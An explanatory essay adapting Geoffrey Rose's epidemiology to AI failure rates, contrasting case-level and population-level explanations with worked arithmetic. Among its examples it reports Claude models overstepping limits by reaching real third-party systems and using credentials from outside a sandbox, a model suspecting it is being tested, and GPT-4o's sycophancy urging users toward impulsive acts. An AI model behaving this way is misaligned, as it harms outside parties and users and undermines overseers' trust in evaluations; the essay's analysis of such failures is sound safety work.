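# Why one AI system fails and why many do: case-level causes, population-level causes and the choice of safety measures

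## What is the difference between explaining one AI failure and explaining a failure rate?

When an AI system in public use goes wrong, there are two questions to ask. The first is why a particular conversation failed when others did not. The second is why so many conversations fail, and why more fail with this system than with another. Epidemiology, the study of the distribution and causes of disease in populations, has long dealt with the same questions about illness. Geoffrey Rose (1926–1993), a British epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, argued that the two questions can have different answers and that they call for different kinds of prevention.

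Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to point people towards help when they mention suicide. A user who has been writing for two hours about a lost job tells it there is no point in carrying on, and the chatbot agrees. An investigator reads the transcript and finds plausible reasons: the conversation was very long, the user never wrote the word "suicide", and the chatbot had gone along with everything else the user wrote. Those reasons may well explain why this conversation failed and the one before it did not.

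But suppose a rival chatbot has a tenth as many such failures, even though its users are much the same and also write long, roundabout messages late at night. The features that distinguish the bad transcript from others would not explain the gap between the two products. The cause could be how the first developer trained the model, the standing instructions the company places before every conversation, or the lack of a second program that checks replies before users see them.

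### Rose's two questions

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) calls one question an excellent starting point: why did this patient get this disease at this time? Rose had first heard it from Roy Acheson and used to ask it of medical students. The trouble was that most research into causes stopped there. It compared sick people with healthy people from the same place and looked for what distinguished them.

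Rose thought that differences in blood pressure among London civil servants were mainly genetic, with habits and surroundings playing a smaller part. Much the same explanation might apply to a group of Kenyan nomads, whose blood pressures varied about as much in proportion. Yet hypertension was common among the Londoners and absent among the Kenyans, because the whole distribution of readings was higher in London. A researcher could therefore know everything about why one Londoner's blood pressure differs from another's and still not know why hypertension is so common in London.

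A much larger comparison, Rose's Intersalt study of 32 countries, gave a similar picture. *Epidemics from the Population Perspective* (Fuller, 2022) reports that the countries' blood pressure curves had similar shapes but lay at different points along the scale. Rose took these shifts to reflect characteristics of populations rather than of the individuals in them. In Fuller's summary, the general claim is that the causes of differences within a population are typically distinct from the causes of differences between populations. Genes tend to vary more within a population than between populations, while environments tend to do the reverse. These are tendencies, so the claim can fail in a particular case, and Fuller prefers to speak of distinct explanations rather than distinct causes.

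Lung cancer among British civil servants shows how much explaining an individual case can differ from explaining a rate. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from the disease. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, but 95% of the lung cancer deaths in the group occurred among smokers. Smoking therefore largely explains why a group of smokers has so many deaths, even though it is a poor predictor of whether a particular smoker will die of the disease.

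The choice of question also affects what people do next. Marmot gives the example of villages with and without clean water. Comparing children within one village might show that those whose families boil their water are ill less often, which naturally leads to advice about boiling water. Comparing the villages with each other leads to engineering works that provide a clean supply.

Rose named these two responses. A *high-risk strategy* finds the units most likely to fail or be harmed and protects or restricts them. A *population strategy* changes a feature of the whole population to lower its failure rate. For blood pressure, a high-risk strategy means screening people and treating those with high readings, while a population strategy means changing what everybody eats. Fuller describes how each strategy affects the *risk distribution*, which is how the probability of a bad outcome is spread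 across a population. The high-risk strategy cuts off the upper end of the distribution, while the population strategy moves all of it downwards. A chatbot company follows a high-risk strategy when it detects signs of distress in a conversation and passes it to a stricter model or a person. It follows a population strategy when it retrains the model that answers everyone.

Rose made the practical part of the argument first, in a 1981 *British Medical Journal* article on the lessons of cardiovascular disease for prevention. The article introduced what became known as the prevention paradox, in which a measure that helps a population greatly may offer little to each member of it. The 1985 paper joined this to the distinction between the two questions about causes. Rose thought that the two strategies seldom compete, but wanted the causes of incidence (the number of new cases over a period)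 to come first. Rose published a book, *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, in 1992. In *Rose's strategy of preventive medicine*, a review of a later edition, Elliott (2009) judged that the book's premise, that mass diseases need population-wide solutions, was as true as ever.

Researchers have recently applied epidemiology to AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapt disease surveillance to public records of AI incidents. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard way to record and score the advice that AI systems give to professionals. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts from air pollution research to study how AI affects health. Most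 of this work borrows methods of surveillance and measurement rather than Rose's distinction. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* does apply the distinction, but to preventing drug and alcohol problems rather than AI failures.

### Failures, and out of how many

An AI system's behaviour is a *failure* if its developer or deployer intended the system to avoid it, whether or not harm follows. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counts only unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour that results in immediate technical harm. The wider definition works better for studying failure rates, because a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user has failed in the same way whether or not the user comes to harm.

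An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or nearly did. Many failures never become incidents because nobody records them. An incident can also happen without a failure, as when a fraudster clones a voice with a tool that works as its maker intended.

A count of failures means little until one knows the *exposure*, which is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur: conversations held, for example, or miles driven. (The word has another sense in the work of Parikh and colleagues, for whom it means people's contact with AI, including contact they never chose.) The *failure rate* is then

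failure rate = failures ÷ exposure,

so the number of failures equals the rate multiplied by the exposure. *MonitrLLM* (2026) supplies a real rate of this kind: 45 failures in 194 conversations with language models, or 23.1%. The figure is high partly because the bar is low. In 15 of the 45 the model answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, and another 11 went down as unspecified dissatisfaction. Some of those would not count as failures under a definition that turns on what the developer intended. Two published failure rates can therefore differ a great deal before anyone has compared the systems themselves.

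They can also differ because of the *population*, the set of units over which one counts failures. In AI the unit might be a conversation, a user, a deployment (one organisation's installation of a system), a model version or an agent run (one attempt by an AI system to carry out a multi-step task by itself). Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that requires the analyst to specify the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the harmful events to count and the period. In their example, the population is conversations in which people in the United States seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the analyst counts how many of these per calendar year involve the AI system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. Another analyst studying the same harm could reasonably count users instead.

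A failure rate can differ depending on whether it is measured per conversation or per user. Suppose 100,000 people each have ten conversations with an assistant, and 1,190 of the million conversations fail. The rate per conversation is 0.119%. If every failure happens to a different person, 1.19% of users have experienced one. If the failures are all ten conversations of just 119 people, only 0.119% of users have. The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, but an investigator would look for different things. In the second case, there must be something about those 119 people, or about how they use the assistant, that needs explaining.

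The failure rate of agent runs also depends on their length. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of failing at least once in a run of 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A developer who reports failures per step and a customer who counts runs with at least one failure could therefore both be right, even though their rates differ by a factor of 95. When each model version has a million conversations, the share of versions that ever fail is uninformative, because practically all of them will fail at least once. It makes more sense to treat each version's conversations as a population and compare the failure rates.

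A *case-level explanation* is an account of why one unit failed while a comparable unit did not. A *population-level explanation* is an account of why one population has a higher failure rate than another population, or than it had at another time.

A test of medical knowledge in language models offers a fairly close parallel to Rose's blood pressure curves. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the same clinical questions. On each of the 15 questions with the worst results, more than half of the models made clinically high-risk errors. All 34 got the very worst question wrong, 33 of them in a high-risk way. The pattern persisted when the conditions changed, for instance when the models were given evidence to read or allowed to search for it. Several questions still had high-risk error rates above 60% on average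 across six set-ups.

If each model's answers are treated as a population, question difficulty is a good case-level explanation in most of these populations. It doesn't explain why one model makes more errors than another, since all of them faced the same questions. The parallel is limited because these 15 questions are the extreme end of the list, and the models may agree less about the rest.

### Two assistants

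This invented example fully separates explaining one failure from explaining a failure rate. Assistant A handles 1,000,000 conversations. The user is in distress in 10,000 of them, and 2% of those fail. Among the other 990,000, the failure rate is 0.1%. Assistant B handles the same number of conversations with the same mix of users, but fails one tenth as often in each group.

| Conversations | Number, for each assistant | Failure rate, A | Failures, A | Failure rate, B | Failures, B |
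|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in distress | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 0.2% | 20 |
| All others | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 0.01% | 99 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.119% | 1,190 | 0.0119% | 119 |

Someone who studies only A's records, or only B's, will soon notice that a conversation with a distressed user is 20 times as likely to fail as any other. Distress is a sound case-level explanation, but it doesn't explain why A has 1,190 failures and B has 119, because each assistant has the same 10,000 distressed conversations. The population-level explanation is the choice of assistant, since something about A makes it ten times as likely as B to fail with every kind of user. The cause of that difference still has to be found, and it might be the training, the instructions or the checks on replies. The choice of assistant can't explain which of A's conversations will fail, because all of them are conversations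 with A.

Exposure can hide the difference in failure rates. If B grows to ten million conversations with the same mix of users, it too will have 1,190 failures. A newspaper that counted failures would rate the two products equally bad, although a conversation with B would still be one-tenth as likely to go wrong.

The example also assumes that A and B have the same mix of users, which is rarely true of real products. Suppose a third assistant has the same risks as A but is popular with people who are having a hard time, so 50,000 of its million conversations involve distress. It will have 1,000 failures in those conversations and 950 in the rest, for a total of 1,950. That is 760 more than A, and the whole difference comes from who uses it. Here distress explains both why one conversation fails and another doesn't, and why one assistant has more failures than the other. Distress played no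 part in the difference between A and B only because they had equal shares of distressed users, so an analyst comparing two real products would have to check those shares before blaming either product.

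## Why can studying individual failures miss a cause that all of them share?

An obvious objection to separating the two questions is that anyone who knew the causes of each of assistant A's 1,190 failures would seem to know everything about the causes of the total. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. On this view, a cause of the rate would have to be one of the causes already known, or else something that somehow acts on a population without acting on any conversation in it.

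Fuller grants the objection. A million cases of Covid-19 involve a million causal chains, each leading from one person's infection to that person's illness. The incidence is the sum of those illnesses, so whatever caused them also caused it. The same is true of diseases with many causes, which just have a longer list. If something new raises the total to 1,000,001, one more person has fallen ill, and the causes of that illness are the causes of the increase. Rose's claim that cases and incidence have different causes is therefore false if taken literally.

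This is why Fuller prefers to speak of distinct explanations. Such explanations are contrastive. They account for why one thing happened and another did not by pointing to a cause that differs between the two, so the relevant cause depends on the comparison. An epidemiologist in Wuhan early in the pandemic, comparing people who had the new syndrome with people who did not, would have been right to answer "the virus". That answer doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why some infected people fall ill while others have no symptoms, since both groups have the virus. The doctor has to look at something like the body's inflammatory response. The virus also doesn't explain why incidence was rising in Florida in June 2020 while it fell in Massachusetts. One plausible reason, which Fuller takes from the epidemiologists Sandro Galea and Katherine Keyes, is that Florida had loosened its social distancing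 policies quickly.

In Fuller's version of Rose's principle, contrastive explanations of incidence are distinct from contrastive explanations of cases. An explanation of incidence typically cites a characteristic of the whole population, such as the average rate at which infectious people pass on the virus. The same events can underlie both kinds of explanation. For example, one infection in a bar explains why Abe is ill and also contributes slightly to the average that explains Florida's curve.

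Fuller also asks for explanations to be stated in full, because short ones leave out the comparison. "Because the tap water is hard" could mean that Akron has hard water and Seattle doesn't, or that Ramesh drinks hard water and Vlada doesn't. Similarly, "the model was too agreeable" might mean that this model agrees with users more than competing models do, or that it agreed more in this conversation than in others. Retraining could be a sensible response in the first case but an odd one in the second.

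The philosopher Alex Broadbent, as Fuller reports, proposes a test for explanations of a difference between groups. If one group has *n* more cases than another, the explanation must be an exposure that is greater in the first group and that caused at least *n* of its cases. It may have caused more than *n*, because some other difference may be working in the opposite direction. Assistant A has 1,071 more failures than B. Users' distress can't explain that gap, because the two assistants have equally many distressed conversations and only 200 of A's failures occurred in them. Poor training could explain it, if it caused at least 1,071 of A's failures. Poor training acts on individual conversations, and a complete list of the causes of A's failures would include it. But nobody has the complete list, and the usual way of building one leaves out whatever all the conversations share.

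### Firewood, oxygen and yellow shanks

A *universal exposure* is a cause that acts on every unit in a population. Rose's example was the hardness of a town's water supply. In Fuller's example, a researcher tries to find out what makes firewood light by comparing lit and unlit heaps, all of them outdoors. The researcher may well discover that dry wood and matches matter, but the comparison cannot reveal that fire needs oxygen, because oxygen surrounds the lit and unlit heaps alike.

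In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) retell an older example about chickens. Some strains develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn, so a bird needs both the right genes and the right feed. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will think the condition is genetic, since only one strain gets it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and gives some birds yellow corn and others white, will blame the diet. Both farmers have observed correctly, but each has held one of the two causes constant and so can't see its effect. Rothman and Greenland point out that indices of heritability have the same problem, because genes that cause a disease don't count towards the index if everybody in the population carries them.

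When a company runs one model for millions of users, the model is the same in every failure, so the failures will appear to come from differences between users or their requests. If someone instead gives the same prompts to twenty models and compares their overall scores, they will attribute the differences to the models. Neither result shows how much users or models matter in general.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a real example. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks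 that accompany Anthropic's general releases were off. Comparing the nine bad runs with the other 34 might help explain what sets off a bad run, but it could not show the part played by internet access, the missing safeguards or the choice of model, because all 43 runs had these in common. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard, which will affect every future run, including those that would have gone well anyway.

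People who know how a system is supposed to work can often spot a shared cause by reading a handful of cases, without a statistical comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All four happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic could recognise the misconfiguration as a cause because it knew the intended set-up and could compare the actual one with it.

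Looking for departures from a plan works less well when the cause doesn't depart from any plan. Nobody can check a model's billions of parameters against a specification of what they should have been. If a training method makes every conversation slightly more likely to fail, investigators will find something unusual to blame in each failed transcript, but they won't find a deviation in the training, because it went exactly as the developer intended.

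### A case-control study of the two assistants

Epidemiologists often search for causes with a *case-control study*. They take people who have a disease (the cases) and a sample of people from the same population who don't (the controls), then compare how common a suspected cause is in each group. The method suits rare outcomes, since researchers can study every case without following everybody else for years. A safety team does something similar when it compares failed transcripts with ordinary ones.

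The two invented assistants show what such a study can and can't find. These are the same conversations as before, sorted by outcome:

| Conversations | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, user in distress | 200 | 9,800 |
| Assistant A, all others | 990 | 989,010 |
| Assistant B, user in distress | 20 | 9,980 |
| Assistant B, all others | 99 | 989,901 |

A team that has only A's records will find distress in 17% of the failed conversations and in just under 1% of the rest. The usual way to express this is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of distress among cases with the odds among controls:

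(200 ÷ 990) ÷ (9,800 ÷ 989,010) ≈ 20.4.

When failures are rare, the odds ratio comes close to the risk ratio, which here is 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20. A team working only with B's records would get an odds ratio of 20.0. The two teams could compare results and agree that the finding holds across products, but neither would know that one product fails ten times as often as the other.

If A's team listed "the user is talking to assistant A" as a suspected cause, it would find this in every case and every control. There would be no unexposed conversations to compare them with, so the odds ratio would require dividing by zero. More transcripts from A or a better statistical model would not help. Even a program that could predict from the transcript exactly which of A's conversations would fail would not explain why so many of them do.

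The fault lies in where the team found its cases and controls. If somebody pools the records of both assistants, there are 1,309 failures, of which 1,190 belong to A. The odds ratio for using A is then

(1,190 ÷ 119) ÷ (998,810 ÷ 999,881) ≈ 10.0,

and the study finds the difference between the products as easily as it finds distress. What a case-control study needs is a population in which the suspected cause varies. That is awkward for AI companies, which can't normally read their rivals' transcripts. A company's own earlier and later versions are often the best comparison it has.

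### User or model?

After a bad failure people want to know whether the user or the model was to blame, and how much. The nearest thing in epidemiology is the *attributable fraction*, the share of failures that would not have occurred had a given cause been absent:

attributable fraction = (actual failures − failures without the cause) ÷ actual failures.

If the 10,000 distressed conversations with A had failed only as often as the others, A would have had 1,000 failures instead of 1,190, so distress accounts for 190 failures, or about 16%. If everybody had used B instead of A, there would have been 119 failures, so the use of A accounts for 1,071, or 90%. The two percentages add up to 106%.

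The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a case that needed two causes is counted under both. Rothman and Greenland give an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. Of those 12 cases, 9 (75%) would not have happened without smoking and 8 (67%) would not have happened without drinking.

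Rothman and Greenland call a set of conditions a *sufficient cause* if together they make the disease inevitable and none is superfluous. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*, and removing any one prevents the cases that depended on that set. A case with five component causes can therefore count towards five attributable fractions, and the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. A component that belongs to every sufficient cause has an attributable fraction of 100%. The internet connection was such a component in Anthropic's four incidents, because Claude could not have reached outside systems without one.

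If the company both removed the effect of distress and brought assistant A down to B's rates, it would prevent 1,090 failures and leave 100. The separate effects of the two measures, 190 and 1,071, add up to 1,261. Assuming that neither measure causes new failures, the difference of 171 is the number of failures that either measure alone would have prevented. In those 171 conversations, the user's distress and the model's weakness were both necessary for the failure.

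The shares also depend on the order of counting. Dealing with distress first prevents 190 failures, and then improving the model prevents another 900. Improving the model first prevents 1,071, and then dealing with distress prevents only 19. So distress is responsible for 190 failures or 19, depending on whether the company has already improved the model. The Shapley value from game theory averages over the two orders, which attributes 104.5 failures to distress and 985.5 to the model. But this split depends on a rule for sharing credit, and someone who preferred a different rule would not be mistaken about the facts.

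The 90% figure also depends on using B as the standard. The use of A would account for 50% of its failures if A were compared with an assistant that fails half as often, and all of them if it were compared with one that never fails. The share due to distress depends on how many users are distressed. The third assistant described earlier has the same risks as A but five times as many conversations with distressed users, and distress accounts for 950 of its 1,950 failures, or 49%.

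There is therefore no single number for how much of a failure was the user's fault and how much was the model's. Rothman and Greenland mention that the law sometimes singles out one component as the "proximate" cause, the one most directly responsible. A percentage can't identify that component, and it can mislead. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. Rothman and Greenland call that reply fallacious, whatever the merits of the estimate. A company would make the same mistake if it argued that, since 80% of its failures involved users who misused the product, the model could be responsible for at most 20%.

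The calculation gives an estimate of how many failures a particular change would prevent if everything else stayed the same. That estimate is usually what a developer needs to choose between two measures.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

One public example of a shared cause is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had not intended any of this, so these were failures in the sense used here. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at 500 million.

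An analyst who had only GPT-4o's conversations from 26 April might have found that the sycophantic replies were concentrated among users who shared personal plans or grievances. That finding could have been true and useful. But comparing that day's conversations with the previous week's would have pointed to the update, while comparing them with each other would not, because the update was behind all of them, good and bad.

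OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Since all this happened within a week, a change in who was using ChatGPT is unlikely to have produced the sycophancy. The comparison is still rough, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of sycophantic replies before, during or after the update, so one can't calculate an attributable fraction.

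A rollback also removes everything in an update at once. This update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal, used to score the model's replies in training, that was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. This looks like a sufficient cause with several components, so testing one component without the others would reveal little. To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without each one. The accounts don't describe such an experiment.

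OpenAI had already made the right kind of comparison before the launch. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups. This makes the model vary, just as pooling the records of A and B does. But OpenAI's test measured approval, through things like ratings, preferences and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, and the users who had the new version seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the favourable numbers. A comparison between populations can only find causes of outcomes that somebody has decided to measure.

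### Three Claude models in a sandbox

For a comparison with actual rates, one can turn to Anthropic's tests of the models it released in November 2026. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which a model can work without touching anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from beyond it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the results:

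| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 broke out in 39% of scenarios, about twelve times as often as the other two models, so something about Mythos 5 itself must have contributed a great deal, at least to its behaviour in tests. With Mythos 5.2 as the baseline, the attributable fraction is (39 − 3.1) ÷ 39, or 92%. Somebody who had tested only Mythos 5 could have compared the scenarios in which it broke out with those in which it did not, and perhaps learned that the credentials were easier to find in some, or that the task was harder to finish without them. That case-level explanation might have led Anthropic to hide credentials more carefully, but it would have left the impression that capable models simply break out when tempted.

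We cannot tell from the rates what that something was. Two versions of a model can differ in training data, reward signals and much else, so naming Mythos 5 as the cause only begins a population-level explanation, just as naming the update did for GPT-4o. With a thousand scenarios for each model, chance could easily produce a gap as small as the one between 3.1% and 3.3%.

A bigger worry is whether models behave the same way in tests as in use. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the lower tendency to escape only as a result from controlled tests. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had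 already listed among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

In principle, suspicion could account for the whole improvement. A model might break out in 39% of the scenarios it believes are real and in none of those it suspects are tests. If it came to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios, its measured rate would fall to 0.39 × 0.08, or 3.1%, with no change in what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. There is no evidence that this happened, and the assumption that suspicion stops the behaviour completely is extreme. But because it is possible, applying the 92% reduction seen in tests to ordinary use requires an extra assumption.

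### Where comparisons between populations go wrong

Comparing versions or products is also difficult, partly because their users may differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If Fable gave fewer dangerous answers per conversation than Mythos, the safeguards could explain it, but so could differences between what the general public and approved security researchers ask. Pogorelec notes that when Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic supplies an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, so some Fable conversations include answers from another model.

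Epidemiologists correct for differences in who belongs to each group through standardisation, which applies the failure rate in each subgroup of one population to the other population's mix of subgroups. With A's mix of users, for instance, the third assistant's rates would produce 1,190 failures, the same number as A, rather than 1,950. Standardisation only works for recorded differences. If the newer version of an assistant attracts more lonely users and nobody measures loneliness, it will look worse than it is. Random assignment, as in an A/B test, avoids this problem by making the groups alike on average in everything, measured or not.

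The problem of universal exposure can also arise when comparing models. B still has 119 failures, and comparing it with A can't show whether they come from something the two have in common. Both might have learned from much the same internet text, or their developers might have used similar training methods. Likewise, comparing the 34 models in the clinical test with each other won't explain why they all got the same question wrong, any more than visiting a second woodyard would reveal that fires need oxygen. Fable and Mythos are the clearest example, because a fault in the model they share would be present on both sides of any comparison between them.

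Shared errors matter for two practical reasons. A company that switches supplier to escape a fault may find that the new model has it too. And if developers judge their models mainly by their rivals' failure rates, the failures that every model commits will come to look like a natural minimum. Finding the cause of those takes a comparison with something that lacks the suspected ingredient: a model trained on different data, say, or people doing the same job without AI. (Shared faults also raise the possibility of many copies failing at the same moment, which matters most when failures are catastrophic.)

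Then there is the temptation to draw conclusions about individual cases from differences between groups. Epidemiologists call this the *ecological fallacy*. Say that two companies use the same model. At the first, 60% of conversations take place in the evening and 0.3% of all conversations fail. At the second, 20% take place in the evening and only 0.1% fail. It is tempting to conclude that evening conversations are riskier. But the detailed figures could look like this:

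| Company | Failure rate, evening | Failure rate, daytime | Failure rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (60% evening) | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.30% |
| Second (20% evening) | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

Evening conversations are safer than daytime ones at both companies. The first company has a higher failure rate for some other reason, perhaps badly written standing instructions, and restricting its service to office hours would raise that rate further. The reverse mistake, drawing conclusions about groups from differences between individuals, is called the atomistic fallacy. A's team would commit it by concluding that, since distress predicts failure, an assistant with a high failure rate must have many distressed users.

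Even a correct explanation of a difference between groups does not identify the individual cases behind it. Fuller imagines that looser distancing rules caused 10,000 of the million infections in a population. We could know that number without knowing which people would have stayed well under the old rules. Likewise, if A's training is responsible for 1,071 of its 1,190 failures, the other 119 would have happened with B as well, and reading the transcripts won't usually reveal which are which. Knowing whether the training caused a particular failure matters a good deal to a user who is suing the company, but much less to an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model. As Fuller observes, the incidence is the same whether the infected person was Abe or Abby, and the features of a population that don't depend on such details are often the ones that authorities can change.

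### When there is no further reason

Sometimes no case-level explanation can be found. A language model produces text piece by piece, typically drawing each piece at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The same model, given the same conversation, can therefore reply well one time and badly the next.

An engineer can take one of A's conversations with a distressed user, cut it off just before the reply that went wrong, and have the model answer from that point a thousand times. If 900 of the replies are bad, something in the conversation made failure likely, and it is worth finding out what. If only 20 are bad, the model answered the same conversation well 980 times, and only random sampling explains the difference. Someone might trace the bad reply to the starting value of the computer's random number generator. But that value has nothing to do with distress, suicide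 or anything else in the conversation, so nobody could use it to prevent the next failure.

Even if this particular failure has no explanation, A's 2% chance of failing does. B fails in 0.2% of conversations of the same kind, so an engineer can ask what in A's training or instructions accounts for the difference.

Chance also limits how much anyone can learn from a small number of runs. If each of the UK institute's 43 runs had the same 21% chance of going wrong, repeating all 43 would often produce anywhere from four to fourteen bad runs. The nine bad runs quite possibly started out no different from the other 34.

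An investigator may still find a convincing story in each of these transcripts. An agent takes many steps, and a random choice early on can lead it to a file or an obstacle that it would not meet in other runs. "It went wrong after it found the password" could be true of one run. But if a random choice led the agent to the password, removing that password may do little to reduce the failure rate, because in other runs different choices will lead the same model to something else it should have left alone.

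## Do most failures come from high-risk uses or from ordinary ones?

When a chatbot fails a user in distress, the distress is often the right explanation. Most failures can still occur in ordinary conversations, as they do with the invented assistant A. Its conversations with distressed users are 20 times as likely to fail as its ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones are 99 times as common and account for 990 of its 1,190 failures (83%).

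Rose thought this pattern so common that Fuller quotes him calling it one of the most fundamental axioms of preventive medicine. *Rose's axiom* is that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. His medical example was Down syndrome, with figures published in 1979:

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
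|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

A mother of 45 or over was about 50 times as likely as a mother under 30 to have a baby with Down syndrome. But mothers under 30 had so many more babies that they had half of all the babies with Down syndrome, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13%.

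The axiom includes the word "may" because the larger, low-risk group does not always produce more cases. Suppose women had their children later, with 45% of births to mothers under 30, 33% to those aged 30–34, 18% to those aged 35–39 and 4% to those aged 40–44. If the risk at each age stayed the same, mothers under 30 would have 16% of the babies with Down syndrome. Mothers aged 35 and over would have 62%, despite having only 22% of births.

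Many diseases fit the axiom. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, an analysis from the Global Burden of Disease study, found the pattern in lower respiratory infections, diarrhoea, heart disease and stroke, where risk rises gradually. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, found the same pattern in dementia. Over 29 years of follow-up in a population sample, most cases came from people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did not develop dementia.

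### The prevention paradox is something else

Rose's *prevention paradox* is that a measure can help a population greatly but benefit each person only a little. Seat belts are an example, since most people who wear one on a given day would have arrived safely without it.

Suppose A's developer halves the risk of failure in every conversation. That prevents 595 failures per million conversations, but the risk in an ordinary conversation falls only from 0.1% to 0.05%. The developer has to apply the measure to 2,000 ordinary conversations to prevent one failure, compared with 100 conversations with distressed users. Doctors call this figure the number needed to treat. As *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* points out, it is lower where the bad outcome is more common, which is why limiting a measure to high-risk people can look attractive.

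Many writers call the axiom the "prevention paradox". *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, for example, defines the term as the situation in which most of a disease's burden comes from people at low or moderate risk, and Walsh and colleagues use it in the same way. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* uses Rose's meaning and draws a political consequence from it: people may be reluctant to support a measure that requires everybody to change their habits but protects only a few of them from harm.

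Fuller treats the paradox as a corollary of the axiom, and it does seem to follow. If low-risk conversations produce most of the failures, any measure that prevents most of the failures has to work largely on conversations that would probably have gone well anyway. But the paradox can also hold when the axiom is false. Suppose 95% of an assistant's failures occur in the riskiest 1% of conversations. Halving the risk of every conversation would prevent half of all failures but do almost nothing for a user in the other 99%.

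Fuller and the philosopher Stephen John also disagree about what the paradox consists of. According to Fuller, John thinks "benefit" here can mean either a lower risk of harm or the avoidance of harm that would otherwise have happened. In the second sense, 595 of A's conversations benefit a great deal from the improved model, although nobody can tell which ones. Fuller objects that this reading turns the population strategy into a high-risk strategy aimed at lower-risk people, and prefers to contrast benefit to individuals with benefit to the population. The number of failures prevented is the same on either reading.

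Both ideas differ from the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary because the harm never came. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people called this the prevention paradox too. A company that repairs a fault before anyone is hurt may face it when somebody asks why the repair cost so much. The preparedness paradox concerns how people judge prevention afterwards, not how risk is spread.

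### How unequal must the risks be?

With only two levels of risk, simple arithmetic settles whether the axiom holds. Suppose a fraction *p* of conversations is high-risk and each of these is *R* times as likely to fail as any other. Their share of the failures is

share = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + 1 − *p*),

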